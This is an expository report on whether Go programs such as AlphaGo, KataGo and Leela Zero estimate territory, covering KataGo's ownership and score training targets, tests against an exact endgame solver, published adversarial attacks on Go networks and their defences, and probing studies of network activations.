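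### KataGo's ownership and score targets

SAI's *α* estimates the score as one number for the whole board, so it does not identify which points belong to whom. KataGo estimates both the score and territory. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, its developer, David Wu, described KataGo as based on, and extending, the kind of technology behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero.

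At the end of each training game, KataGo's program records the winner, the final score and the owner of every point on the board. The network learns to predict all three from earlier positions. According to Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the penalty for wrong predictions of ownership is

−(1.5/*b*²) Σ *o* log *ô*,

where *b* is the width of the board and the sum runs over every point and both players. The target *o* is 1 if the player finally owns the point, 0 if the opponent does, and 0.5 if they share it. The network's prediction is *ô*. If Black finally owns a point and the network gave Black a 90% chance of owning it, that point adds about 0.11 to the sum. If the network gave Black only 10%, it adds about 2.3.

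The network predicts the final score by giving a probability for each possible margin, and two further penalties apply to this prediction. The first is smaller when the network gives the exact margin a high probability. The second is smaller when the network puts most of the probability near the right margin, so a prediction that misses by 2 points is penalized less than one that misses by 40.

KataGo's training needs finished games to produce these targets. AlphaGo Zero resigned most of its lost training games, but KataGo plays its training games to the end, searching less once the result is practically certain. It also varies the komi, usually staying within a point or so of 7 but occasionally moving much further away.

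Wu explains that the targets help because a program can learn little from a single result. Suppose a program loses a game because it misjudged a group in one corner. If it learns only that it lost, it has to work out from many other games which part of the board it misjudged. With the ownership target, the errors are concentrated in that corner, so training can correct the mistake from fewer examples.

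To measure the benefit, Wu compared the full version of KataGo with versions that each lacked one of its new features, after about two days of training. The full version reached an Elo rating of 1329, while the version without the ownership and score targets reached 1139. The 190-point gap means that the full version should win about 75% of games between the two. The version without the targets needed about 1.65 times as much training as the full version to reach the same level. Of the six features Wu tested, these targets had the largest effect.

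Wu removed the ownership and score targets together, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from ownership. The benefit lasted beyond early training, until the end of the two-day runs, when the programs played at about the level of human professionals.

Ti-Rong Wu and colleagues had earlier used similar targets to train a network on existing games. According to David Wu, the targets improved the network's predictions of the results of human games and made the program that used it slightly stronger.

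### How KataGo values extra points

KataGo's search also uses the score, but gives it much less weight than winning. If *x* is the final margin, the value of the result is

*u*(*x*) = sign(*x*) + *c* · (2/π) · arctan((*x* − *x*₀)/*b*).

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, as in AlphaGo. The second rises with the margin but levels off for very large gains and losses. At the start of each search, the program sets *x*₀ to the margin the network predicts, so the curve is steepest where extra points are realistic. Wu set *c* to 0.5 for the first two days of KataGo's main training run and 0.4 afterwards.

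Suppose KataGo expects to win by 10 points on a full-sized board, with *c* at 0.4. A slack move that gives up one point of the board reduces the margin to 8. If the result is certain, this lowers the second term by about 0.027. A one-percentage-point shift in the chance of winning changes the first term by 0.02, so giving up the point has the same effect as losing 1.3 percentage points of winning chance. In the earlier model of AlphaGo's objective, giving up a point from a lead of 6.5 had about a hundredth of that effect.

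KataGo can still give up points for safety. If a solid move loses one point but raises its chance of winning by 3 percentage points, it should play the move. It also shouldn't risk the game for a big win. Twenty extra points of margin are worth about 10 percentage points of winning chance, and no gain over the expected margin, however large, is worth more than 20 percentage points. KataGo's objective is therefore closer than AlphaGo's to how a strong professional plays when ahead.

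Wu added the score term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and better at handicap games, in which the stronger player starts at a disadvantage. With this term, KataGo still became very strong. After 19 days of training, it beat ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero, in about 60% of their games.

The forum thread *Board evaluations unbiased by komi* (2022) lists separate settings in KataGo's configuration for how much weight to give winning and the score. A researcher could repeat the SAI experiment on the full-sized board by setting the score weights to zero and counting the slack moves in won endgames. The network would still predict the owner of every point, so any increase in slack moves would come from the change in objective.

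### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's developers have changed its networks considerably since 2019 but still train them on the score. In 2026 the official KataGo website stated that the program "can predict score and territory". By then, volunteers had contributed more than 95 million training games to a run that began in November 2020, and a new, very strong network joined it in April 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports a later network design based on transformers, the architecture that large language models use.

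According to a 2025 copy of the KataGo documentation, the network also learns to predict how the search's estimates of the chance of winning and of the score will average out over roughly the next 6, 16 and 50 turns. It also predicts how wrong its short-term estimates are likely to be, and the search gives less weight to evaluations with a large expected error. The expected error is low in calm positions and rises sharply when a fight breaks out.

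KataGo partly addresses Spight's worry about programs that give up points because of a mistaken evaluation. Its search makes some allowance for its likely errors, and the score term rewards keeping spare points. But the search can allow only for errors that the network has learned to predict.

When the game is nearly over, KataGo slightly favors passing if passing and playing on would give the same score. After several passes in a row, it stops playing in areas that are provably safe. These rules remove some pointless moves but do not make its endgame perfect. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) tested it on endgames that a computer had solved exactly, and it succeeded in 90.8% of its matches against the solver.

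### Why KataGo's territory estimate does not settle the question for AlphaGo

KataGo predicts who will own each point because Wu trained it to do so. Its network also receives some territory as input, in a grid marking areas that an algorithm has proved safe however many moves the opponent plays there. KataGo shows that a network of this general kind can learn to estimate territory well. AlphaGo's network was not trained to predict ownership, so it might have learned such an estimate or found another way to predict the winner.

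The benefit for learning is more relevant, because it suggests that knowing who owns each point helps a network predict who will win. This gives some reason to expect that a network trained only on results would also learn to estimate ownership if it trained for long enough. But the version of KataGo without the targets may have been slower either because it learned to estimate ownership only gradually or because it relied on other features that predict the winner less well. Wu's experiment measured the program's strength, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

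SAI is closer to AlphaGo in one way, because its network learned to estimate the score from wins and losses alone. But unlike AlphaGo, SAI had an output for the score and trained on games with varied komi. It could also have learned the score without estimating who owned each part of the board.

Leela Zero is a better stand-in for AlphaGo than either program. It trained on wins and losses at a fixed komi, with no target for ownership or the score, and its networks are public. If researchers found an estimate of territory inside one of them, they could rule out that the network had been explicitly trained to produce it.

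## Positions in which misjudging territory loses the game

Researchers can test a program's grasp of territory from its moves alone if they choose positions where a mistake about territory loses the game. If White can win by only half a point, a program designed to maximize its chance of winning needs the best move as much as one designed to maximize its score, so disregard for the margin cannot explain an error.

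The program may still err either because it misjudges who will own some part of the board or because it judges every area correctly but settles them in the wrong order. A correct move may also come from searching to the end of the game, so it helps to test the network without search as well as the full program.

### Endgames with a known answer

In *Analysing KataGo*, Asmaul Husna and Martin Müller compared KataGo with a program that plays certain endgames perfectly. They started from 22 puzzles in *Mathematical Go*, a 1994 book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White moves first in each puzzle and wins by half a point with perfect play.

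The puzzles are hard for people too. According to Husna's master's thesis, *Analyzing KataGo* (2024), Berlekamp once set up a plausible endgame position and beat one of Japan's champions from it. They then swapped sides, and Berlekamp won again.

Müller's exact solver works as follows.

1. It finds the stones that the opponent cannot capture and the territory they enclose, and treats both as settled.
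2. It divides the remaining points into separate regions. Safe stones lie between them, so a move in one region does not affect another.
3. In each region it generates every possible sequence of moves and counts the score at the end. It includes sequences in which one player moves twice in a row, because the opponent may have played elsewhere in between.
4. It works back from those scores to give each position in the region a combinatorial game value, which records what each player can reach by moving first.
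5. It calculates how much each available move improves its player's position, called the move's incentive, and compares the incentives across the whole board.

If Black can move from a position *p* to *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ and White can move to *w*₁, …, *w*ₘ, the value of *p* is

*C*(*p*) = { *C*(*b*₁), …, *C*(*b*ₙ) | *C*(*w*₁), …, *C*(*w*ₘ) }.

For example, a region where Black gets 4 points by moving first and nothing if White moves first has the value {4 | 0}. The solver keeps both results, along with any later threats, rather than averaging the two as people do, so it avoids the inexactness Redmond complained of.

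One incentive dominates another if it is at least as good whatever else is on the board. When one move's incentive dominates all the others, the solver plays that move without reading further. Some incentives are not comparable, because the better move depends on the other regions, and the solver then searches only the moves whose incentives are not dominated. It can solve endgames more than 60 moves long.

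The solver has to prove that the regions are independent. It could not do this for the puzzles as printed, so Müller had made modified versions with the same local values and safer walls. Husna and Müller added 126 positions from games that the solver played against itself, starting from nine of the modified puzzles. They took another 371 from simplified versions of the largest puzzle, which has 29 regions.

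### How often KataGo found the right move

Husna and Müller tested a strong KataGo network and a much smaller, weaker one. They set the program to Japanese rules and adjusted the komi so that White would win by half a point. The table shows how often each network chose a move that the solver had proved optimal, averaged over five runs.

| Positions | Number | Weak network alone | Strong network alone | Weak, 100 simulations | Strong, 100 simulations |
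|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 40.0% | 58.2% | 43.6% | 73.6% |
| Modified puzzles | 22 | 35.5% | 61.8% | 40.9% | 77.3% |
| From the solver's games | 126 | 78.4% | 94.3% | 84.0% | 98.3% |
| From the largest puzzle | 371 | 95.8% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 99.7% |

The scores in the last two rows are high partly because the positions are easier, often with four to ten winning moves. Most of the original and modified puzzles have only one or two. In a puzzle with 20 unsettled points, picking one at random would succeed 5% to 10% of the time. The strong network chose correctly in about 60% of the puzzles without reading ahead, so it had learned a good deal about which small plays matter.

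With search, the strong network failed on only one of the 371 positions from the largest puzzle. Black was to move there and was losing anyway. Husna describes what seems to be the same position, in which Black chose a move that lost by 1.5 points instead of 0.5. The mistake did not change the winner, so it is weaker evidence than the errors KataGo made as White.

Husna and Müller also checked whether KataGo chose the move with the best incentive. In 345 of the positions from the largest puzzle, one incentive dominated the others. With search, the strong network always chose a move that preserved the best final score, but only 73.8% of its choices had the best incentive. The other choices were like the AlphaGo move that Spight called a misstep, which was slightly too small in general but harmless in the position where it was played.

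Husna and Müller concluded that KataGo searches for any winning move and gives less weight to small differences between moves. That fits the results, but the network may also have failed to learn those differences. Without search, the strong network chose the move with the best incentive in 72.8% of the same positions and the weak one in 55.1%, so more training helped.

### Matches against the solver

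The 90.8% success rate mentioned earlier comes from 120 positions in which KataGo played White against the solver. KataGo won 109 and lost 11, while the solver won all 120 when it played White. KataGo also won all 333 matches from simplified versions of the largest puzzle. *Analysing KataGo* reports a search of 500 simulations per move, but Husna's thesis reports 100.

A player needs several correct moves in a row to keep a half-point win. If each move had a 98.3% chance of being right, the chance of getting six in a row right would be about 90%. KataGo's losses in the matches are therefore roughly what we would expect from its accuracy on single moves.

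Many of the mistakes involved long corridors, which are narrow passages into a player's area that the opponent can enter one point at a time. Several corridors can have almost equal values, and KataGo often made a simple capture that was worth slightly less than the best move. In *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, Haque, Husna and colleagues summarise this as a bias toward capturing moves.

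Most of these errors come from misjudging how much a move is worth. The Japanese champion's defeats suggest that a player could know who owned every settled part of the board and still choose the wrong corridor. The weak network made a cruder error when it missed the only winning move in an endgame with just three unsettled points. Once the strong network had 100 simulations, it made no mistakes in small endgames.

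### When more search made the choice worse

Husna and Müller repeatedly doubled the search from 100 to 102,400 simulations. The weak network's results improved, although it still solved only about 60% of the original and modified puzzles. The strong network improved at first and then got worse.

The decline may be partly noise, since each hard set had only 22 puzzles and Husna reports that success rates varied by 20% to 30% between runs. Two individual puzzles show more clearly what went wrong.

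In one position, White has a single winning move. KataGo's network gave that move a probability of 10% and gave three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%. Even with 200,000 simulations, KataGo never settled on the winning move. Haque and colleagues report that it estimated White's chance of winning at 30% to 34%, when the true figure was 100%.

In the other puzzle, four moves win. KataGo began choosing one of them after about 1,600 simulations, but with a longer search it switched to a losing move. It rated both winning and losing moves as likely to win, so its choice depended on small differences between inaccurate evaluations. Extra search helps only if it reaches positions that the network evaluates more accurately.

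Husna and Müller recorded KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning in these cases, but not its predictions of who would own each point. Their results therefore cannot show whether KataGo assigned a point to the wrong player or misjudged the order of play.

KataGo's overall success is hard to explain unless it tracks points closely. A program with only a rough sense of being safely ahead would not find the only move that wins by half a point. But KataGo's success, like its ownership predictions, does not settle whether AlphaGo has a concept of territory.

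### Stones that should not matter

The endgame puzzles leave most of the board settled. Other researchers have looked for positions where a program misjudges something worth much more than one point. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* by adding one or two meaningless stones to positions from real games.

Lan and colleagues used KataGo's ownership output to decide where the stones could go. The output for a point ranges from −1, if White will certainly own it, to +1, if Black will. They allowed a stone only where this value was above 0.8 or below −0.8, and only if KataGo, searching with 800 simulations, estimated that the stone changed the chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points.

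The researchers then looked for a changed position in which a program would abandon a good move for a much worse one. In one example, Black could kill a large white group. After they added two stones on the edges of the board, KataGo, playing Black with 50 simulations, saved four of its own stones instead of killing the group.

An attack counted as successful if it found at least one such position in a game. Against KataGo's network without search, adding up to two stones worked in 82% of games, even when the new move had to lower the chance of winning by at least 70 percentage points. For Leela Zero the figure was 93%. Each game offered about 600,000 changed positions to try, so these figures measure how easily an extensive search finds a failure, not the error rate in ordinary play.

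Search reduced the problem but did not remove it. In each of 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, Lan and colleagues found a position that misled KataGo's network without search, using a 50-point threshold. When KataGo searched with 50 simulations per move, they succeeded in 68% of the games.

Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were pointless in 90% of them, and agreed about the rest after discussion. They could confirm that the new move was wrong in every example from a network playing without search, but in only 70% of the examples from a program using search, whose errors were subtler.

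The failures have less to do with territory than they appear to, because the networks also receive recent moves as input, and Lan and colleagues found that the networks relied too heavily on the last move. In the example above, KataGo's network found the killing move again when the input showed a relevant white move as the latest. Averaging the network's choices over two orderings of the recent moves reduced the success rate of attacks that add one stone from 84% to 58%.

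Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, objected that such positions are unrealistic, because the move history implies that the program has just chosen a poor move. This is a fair objection to using the positions to measure playing strength. But they still show that a program can estimate territory without using the estimate well, since it can identify an area as settled and then choose a different move because of an irrelevant stone there.

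### Large circular groups

Wang and colleagues found failures that occur in complete games. They trained an adversary program by having it play against a fixed KataGo network and learn only from its own moves. The adversary could consult KataGo's network while choosing moves, but on the board it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The resulting adversary loses to amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any person. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million simulations per move, which can take more than an hour on good consumer hardware.

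The adversary builds a group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with a large ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. Cohen's *The weakness of AI Go programs* describes a position where the ring and the group inside it each have only one eye. Whichever runs out of liberties first will be captured, but KataGo keeps playing elsewhere until it is too late to save the ring.

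Misjudging whether a ring of stones will survive is a very large mistake about territory. If a ring of 40 stones dies, those 40 points go to the opponent, which moves the margin by 80 points, not counting the areas the ring was protecting. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records. Without help from a program, this player won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have used the method against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, SAI and the Chinese program FineArt.

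Cohen suggests that people cope better because they can count the liberties of each group separately and compare the totals. A program's search mixes the moves that fill those liberties with moves everywhere else, so it has to examine many more sequences. This explains why extra search helps so slowly, but not why the network misjudges the ring.

### Passing with a lead that did not count

An earlier adversary from the same project exploited the way a game ends. It took one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board. KataGo surrounded most of those stones and then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too.

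Two human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and count the area as KataGo's. The researchers used a scoring rule from computer Go that skips this agreement. An empty region counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones, so one dead stone can keep a large area from counting. Their version of the rule did remove enemy stones automatically, but only from areas that a player would keep even by passing every turn.

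The team examined 250 games in which KataGo's network played without search. The network passed and lost in 247 of them. After its last move before passing, it predicted that it would win by 134.5 points on average, but it was one move from losing by about 86.

People disagree about how much this matters. Lan and colleagues did not consider it a realistic defeat, since KataGo would win under ordinary human judging. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained on the literal rule, and that they had switched off the optional features that make it pass as a person would. Haque and colleagues call the behaviour an implementation bug with an easy fix.

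Cohen gives a different explanation, that the programs think in terms of Japanese scoring despite training only on Chinese scoring. That cannot be quite right for KataGo, which trained on both. Wang and colleagues suspected that the adversary's games were too different from those in KataGo's training.

The games KataGo lost by passing too early are poor evidence that it has no concept of territory. The areas it failed to score were territory in the ordinary sense, since the adversary's stones could not live there. KataGo passed before capturing the stones that the literal scoring rule required it to capture. A small amount of search prevented this, and the adversary lost every test game once the researchers blocked these early passes.

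### Attempts at a defence

The circular attack has been much harder to fix. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with circular groups. By May 2023 the new network almost always beat the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the improved network.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. The first alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The second replaced the usual convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

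The table shows how newly trained circular attacks did against each defence. The second figure for the December 2023 network comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Defended program | Simulations per move | Games won by the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
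| Nine rounds of alternating training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers received different amounts of training, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, but they do show that no defence solved the problem. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against, but a new adversary still beat it with a different arrangement of stones inside the ring. People find all these versions of the attack about equally easy to handle.

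The defences did increase the computing power needed for an attack. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary with less than 5% of the computing power used for the nine-round defence. The adversary won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when KataGo used 4,096.

Researchers also found an attack that doesn't use a circular group. KataGo gives away two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. This attack beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 simulations, though it won less often when KataGo searched more. The network's input marks the moves that the repetition rule forbids, so the network had the information it needed to avoid the mistake.

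KataGo's developers added positions from these attacks to its training in February 2024, but the May 2024 network still lost most games to a new circular attack. KataGo's 2025 and 2026 networks have trained for much longer, and some use transformers. The 2024 results can't show how vulnerable these newer networks are, but they give little reason to expect that a transformer alone would fix the weakness.

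### An estimate with gaps

A program with no estimate of territory should fail in ordinary games, where groups live and die in familiar ways and the result often depends on a few points. KataGo fails mainly against opponents that trained to exploit it, or against players who learned the method from them. This pattern suggests that KataGo has an estimate of territory that is accurate for positions common in its training but unreliable for some that were rare.

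KataGo's developer proposed that the network learns a local method for deciding whether a group is alive, and that this method does not work on larger groups. A simple method of this kind would pass a count of liberties from each stone to its neighbours. In a ring of stones, the count would travel all the way round and might include the same liberties twice.

The vision transformer's failure suggests that convolution is not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same weaknesses, so neither side has much reason to build a ring and attack it.

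Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on two boards that differed by one stone, so that the ring was complete on one and broken on the other. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, but at the 26th a few channels responded very differently. Training against the circular attack changed the same channels in a similar way. This suggests that a specific part of the network's evaluation is faulty, although comparing two boards cannot show exactly what those channels compute.

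The charge that the programs lack a concept still has some merit. Tseng and colleagues write that the programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily. A person who understands eyes and liberties can work out whether a ring is alive without having seen one before. KataGo evidently does not apply the definition this generally, though it predicts ownership well in most games.

But this weakness doesn't show whether a program estimates territory, because the circular attack works against both KataGo, which trained on ownership, and Leela Zero, which did not. AlphaGo had a similar design and may well have shared the weakness, although nobody has tried the attack on it. The closest test involved a private replica of AlphaZero. According to Wang and colleagues, another team trained an opponent that won 65% of games against the replica when the replica used 800 simulations per move.

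## Looking for territory inside game-playing networks

A program's moves give only indirect evidence of what its network computes. Researchers can get more direct evidence by recording the numbers inside the network and checking whether they contain an estimate of territory.

Researchers can't look for a concept of territory inside AlphaGo or AlphaGo Zero because DeepMind never released their weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. According to its documentation, *Leela Zero* would play about as well as AlphaGo Zero if it had AlphaGo Zero's weights and comparable hardware.

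Researchers therefore have to study other networks in place of AlphaGo's, mainly those of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. These are imperfect substitutes because the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol also learned from human games and used rollouts.

### How a probe works

A neural network processes a position in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones called activations. In Leela Zero's largest network, each of 40 blocks of layers produces 256 activations for every point on the board, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them.

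A probe is a simple model that predicts a chosen quantity from these activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts probes among the most widely used tools for studying networks. To look for territory, a researcher would record the activations for many positions and work out who eventually owned each point. The researcher would then fit the probe on some of the games and test it on the others, without changing the network.

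If *h* is the list of activations at one point, a linear probe estimates the chance that the player to move will own that point as

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))).

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. The researcher chooses the *w* and *b* that make the predictions as accurate as possible.

The probe has to be simple because the board already contains all the information needed to work out territory. A complicated probe could learn to judge life and death by itself, so its success would show nothing about the network. A linear probe avoids this problem because it can only add up what the network has already computed.

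Even a linear probe needs a baseline, because near the end of a game, guessing that each empty point belongs to the owner of the nearest stone would usually be right. The researcher should therefore fit the same kind of probe to the raw board and to an untrained network with random weights. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes such a comparison for the board game Othello. Probes of an untrained network failed, which indicated that the information found in the trained network came from learning.

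A successful probe still shows only that the information is present. For example, a network might compute how many stones each player has while counting liberties, but never use the totals.

### Go terms in two policy networks

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used linear probes to look for the concepts that Go players talk about. They collected 10,000 games that volunteer teachers had reviewed move by move, and used the 9,524 played on full-sized boards. These games had about 458,000 comments, half of them 14 words or shorter.

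Tomlin and colleagues probed two policy networks. One had learned to predict moves from 228,000 games and played at the level of a strong amateur. The other was ELF OpenGo's. The probes' task was to predict which of 30 common Go terms appeared in the teacher's comment on each position. The researchers also tested 60 control words, such as "the" and "looking".

They scored each probe by how well it ranked positions. Suppose we pick one position at random whose comment contains "territory" and another whose comment doesn't. The score is the chance that the probe rates the first as more likely to have the word in its comment. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

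| Term | Network trained on recorded games | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki (a standard local sequence) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Moyo (a large area that might become territory) | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Influence | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Gote | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Territory | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Alive | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Sente | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Point | 0.59 | 0.61 |

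Go terms were significantly easier to predict than control words. They were also easier to predict from the first network than from an untrained copy of it. The probes usually did best on the middle to late layers, which suggests that the terms correspond to something the networks compute in several steps.

The low score for "territory" is weak evidence that the networks represent it poorly. Almost every Go position has territory, but a teacher mentions it only when it seems important. The probe had to predict the teacher's choice of words, not who owned which points. "Point" is even harder to predict, because it can mean a place on the board or a unit of score. Pincers and joseki mostly occur early in the game, so a probe could do well on those words partly by recognising the opening.

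Tomlin and colleagues also wrote rules to identify four patterns directly from the board. One was an eye, which they defined as an empty region surrounded by stones of one colour. The probes scored 0.96 and 0.98 on average for these patterns, and did best in the early layers. This definition of an eye is close to a beginner's idea of territory, but it leaves out the difficult part, which is judging whether stones are alive or dead. It excludes any region that contains enemy stones, even dead ones, and doesn't require the surrounding stones to be alive.

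The small move-prediction network mentioned at the start of this report gives a more direct sign of territory. KataGo's developer, who trained it before starting KataGo, included a step that summarised 16 grids of activations across the whole board. One grid was active in regions that the player to move controlled, and another in regions that the opponent controlled. A later version of the network marked a dead white group correctly. Other grids marked unfinished borders and areas where a move was urgent.

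Averaging a grid of controlled regions over the board gives roughly the share that one player holds, which is close to counting area. The network was never given scores or game results. The developer identified these grids by looking at them and suggested that the network used them to decide when to take risks, but he did not test this by changing them. AlphaGo's policy network also learned by predicting human moves, so it may have developed something similar, although it had no step that summarised the whole board.

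### A language model that uses the terms

*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (Chen, Deng and Paullada, 2026) studies a program with the opposite problem to the one AlphaGo supposedly has. The program, LoGos, is a language model that recommends Go moves and explains them in words. Chen and colleagues trained it further on the comments that Tomlin and colleagues had collected, on labels for Go terms and on KataGo's estimates of the chance of winning.

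They then tested whether the model could recognise atari, a move that leaves an enemy group with one liberty. They made 1,000 pairs of positions that differed in the location of a single stone, so that the same move was atari in one position but not in the other. The model labelled both positions correctly in only 14.6% of pairs, while random guessing would average 25%. In 58.1% of pairs, it labelled the move atari in both positions.

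The model's label also correlated with its choice of move. In the positions where the move was not atari, it was much worse than an alternative elsewhere. In only a minority of these cases did the model rate one move above 50% and the other below. Within that minority, it preferred the bad move 91% of the time when it wrongly called that move atari, and 50% of the time when it correctly said the move was not atari. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the label caused the preference.

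A program can therefore use a Go term fluently without being able to apply it. This is a reason not to judge by a program's explanations whether it has a concept of territory. AlphaGo couldn't explain its moves at all, but that isn't evidence that it lacked the concept.

### Ownership maps from two programs

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) compares estimates of territory from KataGo and Leela Zero. The paper uses KataGo's ownership map to study human play, and the comparison was meant to check that the map did not merely reflect how KataGo was built.

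Leela Zero has no output that predicts who will own each point, so the researchers had it play each position to the end 200 times, searching 20 positions per move. They recorded who owned each point at the end and averaged the results into a map. They did this for 50 positions from 70 games between AlphaGo and professionals, and compared the maps only on empty points.

The two maps agreed well. Their correlation was mostly between 0.70 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement and unrelated maps would average about 0. On the maps' scale from −1 to +1, the average difference at a point was mostly between 0.15 and 0.35, or about 8 to 18 percentage points in the chance that Black would own it. Even in the positions with the largest differences, the maps broadly matched in which groups they showed as alive and where they placed the main borders.

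This shows that Leela Zero's play leads to much the same division of the board that KataGo predicts, but not that Leela Zero's network contains a map of territory. The researchers built the map by counting finished games, and they could have done the same with any program that plays to the end, even one that played at random, though the map would have been less accurate.

AlphaGo could also have produced such a map by averaging the final positions of its rollouts point by point, but it kept only the winner of each rollout.

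The main finding of Cerioli and colleagues is that human professionals have played with more "strategic tension" since 2016 than before, which brought them closer to strong programs. Tension is high when the fates of many groups and unsettled areas depend on each other. The researchers measured it by adding random stones to a position and using KataGo's map to record which areas changed ownership together.

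They attribute the rise in tension among professionals to learning from AI. The timing fits only partly. Tension peaked between 2016 and 2019, but it began to rise after 2008, when programs were still far weaker than professionals. Tension was also highest among beginners, whose games are full of local fights, and fell as players got stronger, so the rise among professionals is unlikely to result simply from better play. However, a historical trend can't show how much of the rise came from studying programs.

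### A Hex program that wastes moves

The closest parallel to AlphaGo's slack moves comes from Hex, where each player tries to join two opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces. Pieces never leave the board, and the game has no draws and no winning margin, so a player with a certain win can waste moves as long as the chain stays safe.

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studied a Hex program that used AlphaZero's method. Its training scored a win as +1 and a loss as −1, with no bonus for winning sooner. Black can always win at Hex with perfect play. Playing as Black on a 9×9 board, the program won 92% of its games against MoHex, an older program that can play perfectly on boards of that size.

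The researchers tested nine concepts that Hex players teach to beginners. One is the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them and either cell would join them. If the opponent takes one, the player takes the other. Another is the dead cell, an empty cell that cannot affect the result, whoever fills it. Neither player should play in a captured cell either, because one of them effectively owns it already.

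For each concept, they generated 2,500 boards with and without the pattern, and trained linear probes to tell them apart. Some patterns might be easy to detect without any knowledge of Hex, so the researchers also scrambled the cells of every board in the same way and trained new probes on the results. Scrambled boards contain the same information but no meaningful Hex patterns. If a probe were right on 95% of the normal boards and 60% of the scrambled ones, the researchers would credit the network with the 35-point difference.

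The probes detected dead and captured cells in the network, though less clearly than most of the other concepts. The researchers let the program play on from 100 boards for each of these two concepts and checked whether it ever filled such a cell. By the end of its training, it still filled one in 25% of the tests.

The network thus carried information about which cells could not matter, but the program sometimes played in them anyway. The program may have rated these moves as highly as useful ones, since a wasted move often doesn't change the result of a won game. Or it may have misjudged the particular cells it filled. Lovering and colleagues left both explanations open. They did not check whether the program filled the same cells that the probe missed, and they did not alter the network to see whether its moves changed.

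Their results for bridges are stronger evidence. On boards where the program could win only by completing a bridge, it learned to do so. When the researchers removed the opponent's threat, so that other moves also won, it completed the bridge less often. In one position where Black could win at once by filling a single cell, the program usually made a different move that delayed the win but kept it certain.

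In another position, three bridges already guaranteed a win for Black. The program gave almost every move a value above 0.98, and in 49 of 100 continuations it took more moves than it needed. Yet its play on boards where it had to use bridges shows that it understood them. A wasted move in a won position is therefore poor evidence that a program lacks the concept that would have prevented it.

Lovering and colleagues themselves made the comparison with AlphaGo, citing move 167 of its second game against Lee. Commentators had called the move "slack", but Lovering and colleagues argued that it was not necessarily a mistake if AlphaGo could still win. The half-point endgames that Husna and Müller gave KataGo are the Go equivalent of boards where only a bridge wins.

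The Hex program also began to pass tests of its play before the probe results improved. Its search found the right moves first, and its network learned the concepts later by imitating the search. This fits Spight's expectation that a strong program finds the decisive endgame play by reading out sequences of moves.

### Material in chess

Chess players count material, the combined value of their pieces, but like the margin in Go, it does not decide the game directly. AlphaZero's training rewarded only the result. McGrath and colleagues probed its chess network at different layers and stages of training. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), this was an especially useful test because AlphaZero had never learned from human games.

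Lovering and colleagues take the chess results to show that the network represented the difference in material mostly in its lower layers, and whether a king was in check in higher ones. The network's representation of the advantage of having both bishops was clearest late in training, in the middle to late layers. So a network can learn a count that people use even when its training does not reward it. This makes it more plausible that a Go network would learn to estimate territory, which is more closely tied to winning than material is in chess.

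### Changing what a network computes

These probing results don't show whether the networks use the information the probes read. Research on Othello shows how to test this. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from a list of the moves so far. Its input never included the board, but probes could read from its activations which squares held which discs.

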